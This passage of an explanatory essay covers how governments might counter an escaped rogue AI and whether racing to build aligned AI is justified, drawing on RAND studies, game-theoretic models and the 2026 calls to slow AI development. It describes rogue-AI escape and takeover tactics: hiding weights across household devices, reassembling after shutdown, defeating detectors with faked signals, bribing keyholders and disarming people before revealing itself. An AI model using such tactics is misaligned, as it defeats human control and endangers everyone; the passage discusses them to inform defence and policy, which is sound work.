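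*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times with different participants. The participants played senior US officials advising the President during a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For example, a government that retaliated against China by mistake would lose a partner it needed to find the AI.

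The one-week delay was part of the exercise's design, not an estimate of how long a real investigation would take. But even a few weeks could matter. Suppose an escaped AI's resources double every 7 days. If governments take 28 days to agree on a response, the AI will have 16 times the resources it had when they started talking. If they take 84 days, as long as the Australian government waited to hear about the Medicare breach, it will have 4,096 times the resources.

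These numbers are invented, and the AI's growth would slow as it ran out of computers that were easy to take over. While the growth lasts, though, making the response twice as strong compensates for only one week of delay. Delay is a serious problem for a pivotal process, which needs the agreement of many institutions that may each take time to decide. Letting one country try a measure and others correct its mistakes is useful before an escape, but after one, the AI keeps growing while they do so.

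### Who should hold the switch

A single company with a powerful AI could respond faster, but Critch wants someone other than the AI companies to build humanity's means of shutting down hardware in an emergency. When an AI escapes, its developer may be the only organisation that understands it and has staff on duty. Governments will probably be too late if they only then start designing equipment, passing laws and asking neighbouring countries for permission. A pivotal process can therefore still help after an escape, but only if it has already produced the tools and settled who may use them. Critch's "AI immune system", for example, would need its emitters in place and its chain of command agreed beforehand.

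Gruetzemacher thinks some of these preparations are much easier to get approved than others. For accidents, such as AI systems that react to one another too fast for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that shut down nuclear reactors. Governments could introduce these now with fairly little political resistance. An AI that deliberately resists would adapt to a fixed rule, so people would have to choose each step and maintain it until they had verified that the danger was over. He sorts these steps by severity.

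| Severity | Steps against an AI that resists |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AIs against it |
| Middle | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computers, coordinating with other countries |
| Highest | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm to people |

The most severe steps could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants leaders to be extremely confident about the threat before taking them, but he admits that they may not be able to become so quickly. Food reserves and backup power would make a mistake less deadly, so leaders might be willing to act on weaker evidence.

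Even a successful shutdown might not get rid of the AI. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, the AI has split its weights among many household devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are restoring the networks, it reassembles the AI, which now knows how people fought it last time. To be nearly certain of preventing this, people would have to replace the network and computing equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts they would, unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

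### The detection dilemma

Any system that shuts down rogue AIs has to recognise them, so its designers face the dilemma described under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A crude detector stops harmless computers or misses the rogue one, while a precise detector needs updates that the AI can attack. To avoid updates, the designers would have to build a detector that never needs correcting, without testing it on later AIs. Instead of attacking the detector, the AI could also shield its own machines from the emitters' pulses or send a false signal that the emitters had fired.

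Anonymousaisafety, the engineer in the same discussion, thought people overestimate what hacking can do. A remote attacker has almost no way to break into a machine that runs only fixed code from memory that can't be rewritten and accepts no unexpected messages. This is a good reply for the switch, which can be simple and never change. But a detector has to examine whatever traffic the AI chooses to send, and probably has to change as AIs do.

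The dilemma is worst for a system that must destroy hardware within seconds, and less severe if investigators use the detector only to decide where to look.

### Pulses, a shutdown of the internet, and hunter AIs

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they are probably an essential part of any overall strategy.

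One measure is to set off nuclear warheads at high altitude so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A pulse at its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, and many data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses might therefore leave the AI's computers working while wrecking the power grid that people depend on.

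One warhead produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. This would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks meeting all the conditions for success may be extremely unlikely, especially worldwide.

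The United States could also try to shut down the internet. The easiest target may be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could still use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown would harm people more than the AI.

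Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private cables would still work. Without preparation, any long shutdown would do great harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry depend on the internet. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find it, and they would have to organise the search without the internet.

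Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI, in one of two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up computing power that the rogue AI would otherwise use. A "hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would have to be capable enough to win and remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Gruetzemacher would rather send in the hunter after people have cut the rogue AI off, because hunting the rogue AI does not immediately deprive it of power or networks.

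Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown. This gives some support to the claim that people would need an AI of comparable power, at least against an opponent that has already spread everywhere. The support is limited because he compared only three options and ruled out measures that need cooperation between countries.

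He concludes that existing technical tools probably can't deal reliably with a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention is essential. He also wants governments to plan together before a crisis, so that they could respond with many local measures instead of a single drastic one. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise similarly wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

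### Making a deal

People could also offer the AI a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to such a conflict. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. A war destroys a share d, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it can expect p(1 − d) from a war, and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful settlement leaves an extra d to divide.

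Suppose people and the AI are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, from fighting, so any split that gives each more than 40 per cent is better for both. In general, if the AI would win with probability p and war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, people should refuse a share smaller than (1 − p)(1 − d), and the AI should refuse to leave them more than 1 − p(1 − d). The table adds three invented cases to this one.

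| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least people should accept | Most the AI should leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the last row, some deals are still better than war for both sides, but the AI gains at most a thousandth of the resources by making one. It might lose more than that by negotiating and then checking that people kept their word. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. He says such models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the losses from a conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger.

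But even an AI that was certain to win a war might prefer to avoid one. If the war would destroy 20 per cent of what it wanted, it would do better to leave people any share below 20 per cent. People's bargaining position therefore depends on how much damage they can do as well as on whether they can win. An AI that understood this would try to remove their ability to do damage before it revealed itself.

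Goldstein expects bargaining to be difficult even between equals, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, people think they have a 60 per cent chance, and war would again destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. The AI then demands at least 64 per cent and people at least 48, which adds up to 112 per cent, so no deal is possible. Such disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind. Many people might also refuse to believe that they had to bargain with an AI.

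Any agreement with the AI would also be hard to enforce. If the AI's resources double every week, it can demand better terms next month, and people have no way to hold it to the old ones. People would then have a reason to attack while they still had a chance, and the AI would have a reason to attack first. People would most want an off-switch, but an AI that accepted one would become weaker and would have to trust them not to use it. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in AI capability so that the balance of power changes less. People could impose such a limit on an AI that still ran on their computers, but hardly on one that had escaped.

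### When nothing works

Once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, what happens to people depends on its goals. They may survive if it has some use for them or is willing to leave them alone. But nobody can directly observe that an AI has such an advantage, and a failed attempt to stop it would not prove that it does, since a different attempt might have worked. It therefore usually makes sense to keep trying. The exception is a measure that would kill enormous numbers of people, such as a long worldwide power cut, because those deaths would achieve nothing if the AI had already won.

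Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can make such an advantage harder to get. If people built their defences on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, they would not have to outthink the AI. For example, a power station could have a rapid shutdown that only a person on site can operate, and robots could require an authorisation code that no computer could guess. Axios reported that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without valid authorisation, though existing versions would need better protection against tampering.

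An AI that couldn't break the code might still persuade or bribe the person who holds it. But that person might refuse or report the attempt, and each additional person the AI needed would give others another chance to discover it while they could still respond.

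## Whether the need for a good AI justifies racing to build it

Most ways of stopping an escaped superintelligence need preparation, and some need an aligned AI that already exists. Some AI developers conclude that they should hurry, because they think only a good AI can stop a bad one, somebody will eventually build a bad one, and careful people therefore have to build a good one first.

The conclusion does not follow from those two premises alone. It also requires that the careful people stay careful while they hurry, and that their hurry not make everyone else much more careless. Someone who thinks people would lose to a misaligned superintelligence without an aligned AI of comparable power can therefore still oppose a race to build one.

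### Who has argued for being first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with others that December. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), that once human-level AI was within reach, the world would need "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all".

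Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected many AIs, rather than a single good one, to contain the occasional bad actor, much as most people contain the few who are dangerous. But he still wanted a careful organisation at the front. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first. That would remove the reason to race a careful rival, provided OpenAI were willing to recognise the rival as careful.

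Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he wants the United States to have it before China does. He also wants the lead to be comfortable for safety reasons, because a country that is barely ahead can't take extra time to work on alignment without risking being overtaken.

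Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use its lead to achieve military superiority. It would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both worry about misalignment, but much of their case for being first is about the danger of dictators controlling an aligned AI.

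Anthropic came closest to making the original argument in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

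People who accept this reasoning but distrust the current leader tend to start another company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each new company may be more careful than the last, but it also adds a competitor to the race.

### When racing pays

Let w be the chance that the careful developer is first, a the chance that its AI is aligned, and b the chance that a rival's AI is aligned if the rival is first. If the first superintelligence decides the outcome, the chance of a safe outcome is w·a + (1 − w)·b. This equals b + w(a − b), so the careful developer being first instead of the rival raises the chance of a safe outcome by only a − b.

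Racing raises w but may lower both a and b, because it leaves everyone less time for safety work. The numbers below are invented, and in each case racing raises w from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Case | Chance of a safe outcome without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are fairly careful | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| Rivals are very careless | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 |
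| Hurrying costs little safety | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 | 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.54 |
| Hardly anyone can align a superintelligence | 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.03 |

In the first case, the careful developer's better chance of winning adds 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.12, but the lost safety subtracts 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, so racing makes things worse. Racing is better in the second case because a rival's victory would be so dangerous, and in the third because hurrying does little damage. In the last case, it hardly matters who wins.

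The formula counts an aligned AI in a dictator's hands as a safe outcome. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fears would count only good outcomes, which lowers b a lot if the rival is an authoritarian state. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore disagree about racing because they have different views of China.

A developer also has to estimate a and b itself, and presumably few developers think they are the careless ones. Imagine two equally matched companies, each of which believes that its own AI would have a 70 per cent chance of being aligned and the other's only 40 per cent. From either company's point of view, the possibilities might look like this:

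| Who hurries | Chance of being first | Own AI aligned | Rival's AI aligned | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Only this company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Only the rival | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Both companies | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

This company thinks it should hurry whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry, and each considers the result worse than if neither had. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or indifferent to safety, as long as each trusts itself more than it trusts the other.

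### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

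A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's ability is public, the leader can calculate how careful to be. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in ability over the second team. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

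| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Safety at enmity 1 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous because the second-best team will risk more to avoid losing. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. If abilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the winner's AI is therefore safe a third of the time with two teams and a sixth of the time with five. But extra teams can reduce the risk if no team much minds losing, since a larger field is more likely to include a very able team that can be careful and still win.

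Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. If no team knows even its own ability, each of n teams chooses a safety of μ/(ne), again up to 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 1/2, compared with an average of 1/3 when abilities are public. Safety is lower with public abilities because a leader that knows a rival is just behind cuts its safety almost to nothing, and a team without that knowledge can't react to a close race.

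The model supports Aschenbrenner's point that a larger lead lets the leader be safer. It does not support the advice to race for that lead, because a team in the model can go faster only by being less careful, while real companies can also buy more chips or hire more researchers. The model also leaves out the options of agreeing on common limits and of not building the AI at all.

A race can also continue because one side doesn't know the other has dropped out. Many of the physicists who wanted the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, and this fear had justified starting the project. Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war by 1942, but this didn't become clear to the Americans until late 1944. The project continued even then, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was no longer a rival.

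### Tegmark's criticism and the reply to it

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked Amodei's strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks companies are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition to build it a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either succeeds, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. In the formula, a and b are both close to zero, so building AGI first achieves nothing.

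He wants governments to allow "tool AI", meaning useful AI that people can control, and to forbid AGI until somebody shows how to control it. He thinks the United States and China would each have a reason to impose such rules on their own companies, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine. They could then press other countries to do the same. This path to the international halt that MIRI wants relies less on trust at the start.

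The best reply is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the race to less careful ones. With w at zero, the chance of a safe outcome is b. The company also loses some influence over regulators and its access to the most capable models, which it needs for much of its safety research. If a is well above b, these are real losses.

Tegmark can answer that he is asking governments to stop everyone, so the reply is about a different proposal. The reply shows why a company might keep building until governments act, but doing so also gives its rivals a reason to continue. Critch feared that even planning a pivotal act would have a similar effect. The reply also loses its force if Tegmark is right about the value of a, because a company that gives its own AI a 5 per cent chance of being aligned cannot justify building it on the grounds that a competitor's AI has a 3 per cent chance.

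### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives and chief scientists had signed it. The number of signers later passed 1,300. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, lists Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among them.

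According to Fortune (2026), frontier lab employees wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now.

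They reasoned that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, which the table of two companies shows. Governments can change that table by making everyone slow down. The US government had already held back individual companies that year. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

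In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

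1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical ability could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a reasonable point about alignment research, but people could also have used those years to work on treaties, inspectors and secure computers, which did not need better models.

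Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the idea, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, since a company can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

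Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His view would be right if each company had enough reason to be careful on its own, but a company that gives up its lead by waiting bears most of the loss, while everyone shares the benefit.

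The governments that would have to enforce a slowdown were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Donald Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting him set its pace. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would benefit from a slowdown that kept the companies in the same order. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to have somebody other than the leading company write the rules.

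### What the companies did next

On 30 November both companies published new proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself and how far companies can go without better safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

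If a company needed three months to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round by at most about 15 per cent, while a 90-day wait could double it. The shorter wait would therefore only modestly slow a company that, by METR's estimate, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic moved staff to security work and, according to The Straits Times, found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

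Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it improves safety. In the first case above, a racing developer had a 60 per cent chance of being first, with a at 0.5 and b at 0.3. If a delay cut that chance to 55 per cent, raising a from 0.5 to about 0.52 would make up for the loss. When the careful developer is only somewhat safer than its rivals, it doesn't lose much by falling slightly behind.

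Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The blog also quotes the company's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company has legal reasons to be truthful in such a warning, so this is some evidence that Anthropic considers the slowdown a real possibility.

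OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It has since decided to publish a measure of its models' progress to help set common thresholds. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, publishing this measure would make the race more dangerous, because rivals would know how close they were to each other. But if the companies also agree on thresholds at which they must all stop and demonstrate safety, they could use the same information to check that nobody had passed one.

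### Whether they have given up the race

Amodei explicitly rejects the argument for rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The "Race to the Top" he wants is instead to show that responsible practices are possible and make other companies adopt them to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

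thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this leads others to race too. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such an AI safely. In the formula, that belief is the value of a, and the case for staying in front depends on it.

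Amodei still accepts most of the argument for racing when the competitors are countries. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending people against carelessly built AI. So although he has slowed the pace and would accept limits on all American companies, he wants democracies to build AI first.

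How much of its lead a developer would lose by slowing down is partly an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without the advantages of following closely. Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models, copy methods that already work, and buy training materials cheaply once these are no longer new. When the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy and slow down as well.

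Computing power also matters less than one might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, that lead would shrink to just under ten months. ChinaTalk concludes that with such limits the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. These estimates are rough, and several slowdowns might eliminate the lead even if one would not. But they weaken the claim that a country that slows down alone will lose to its rival.

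OpenAI's proposal departs further from the argument for racing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). They also reject a race with a single winner, and according to NDTV Profit they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control over humanity's future.

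If this is right, it casts doubt on the first step of the racing argument as well as the last. If people can't safely have an aligned AI far beyond their understanding, they can't rely on one to protect them from a misaligned AI that is just as far beyond it. The limit would then have to apply to everyone, because a defender that kept to it could be hopelessly weaker than an attacker that ignored it. OpenAI wants shared safety standards, but its stated reason, which Mint also quotes, is to let progress continue without more cautious companies losing ground to their competitors. It intends to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

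Some politicians consider all of this inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. The bill would test how far Amodei's objection to a pause depends on other countries. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, then fear of rivals keeps Anthropic in the race, and a verifiable treaty would remove that fear. Otherwise, he also wants to build the AI for its benefits, and would need to defend the risk even without rivals.
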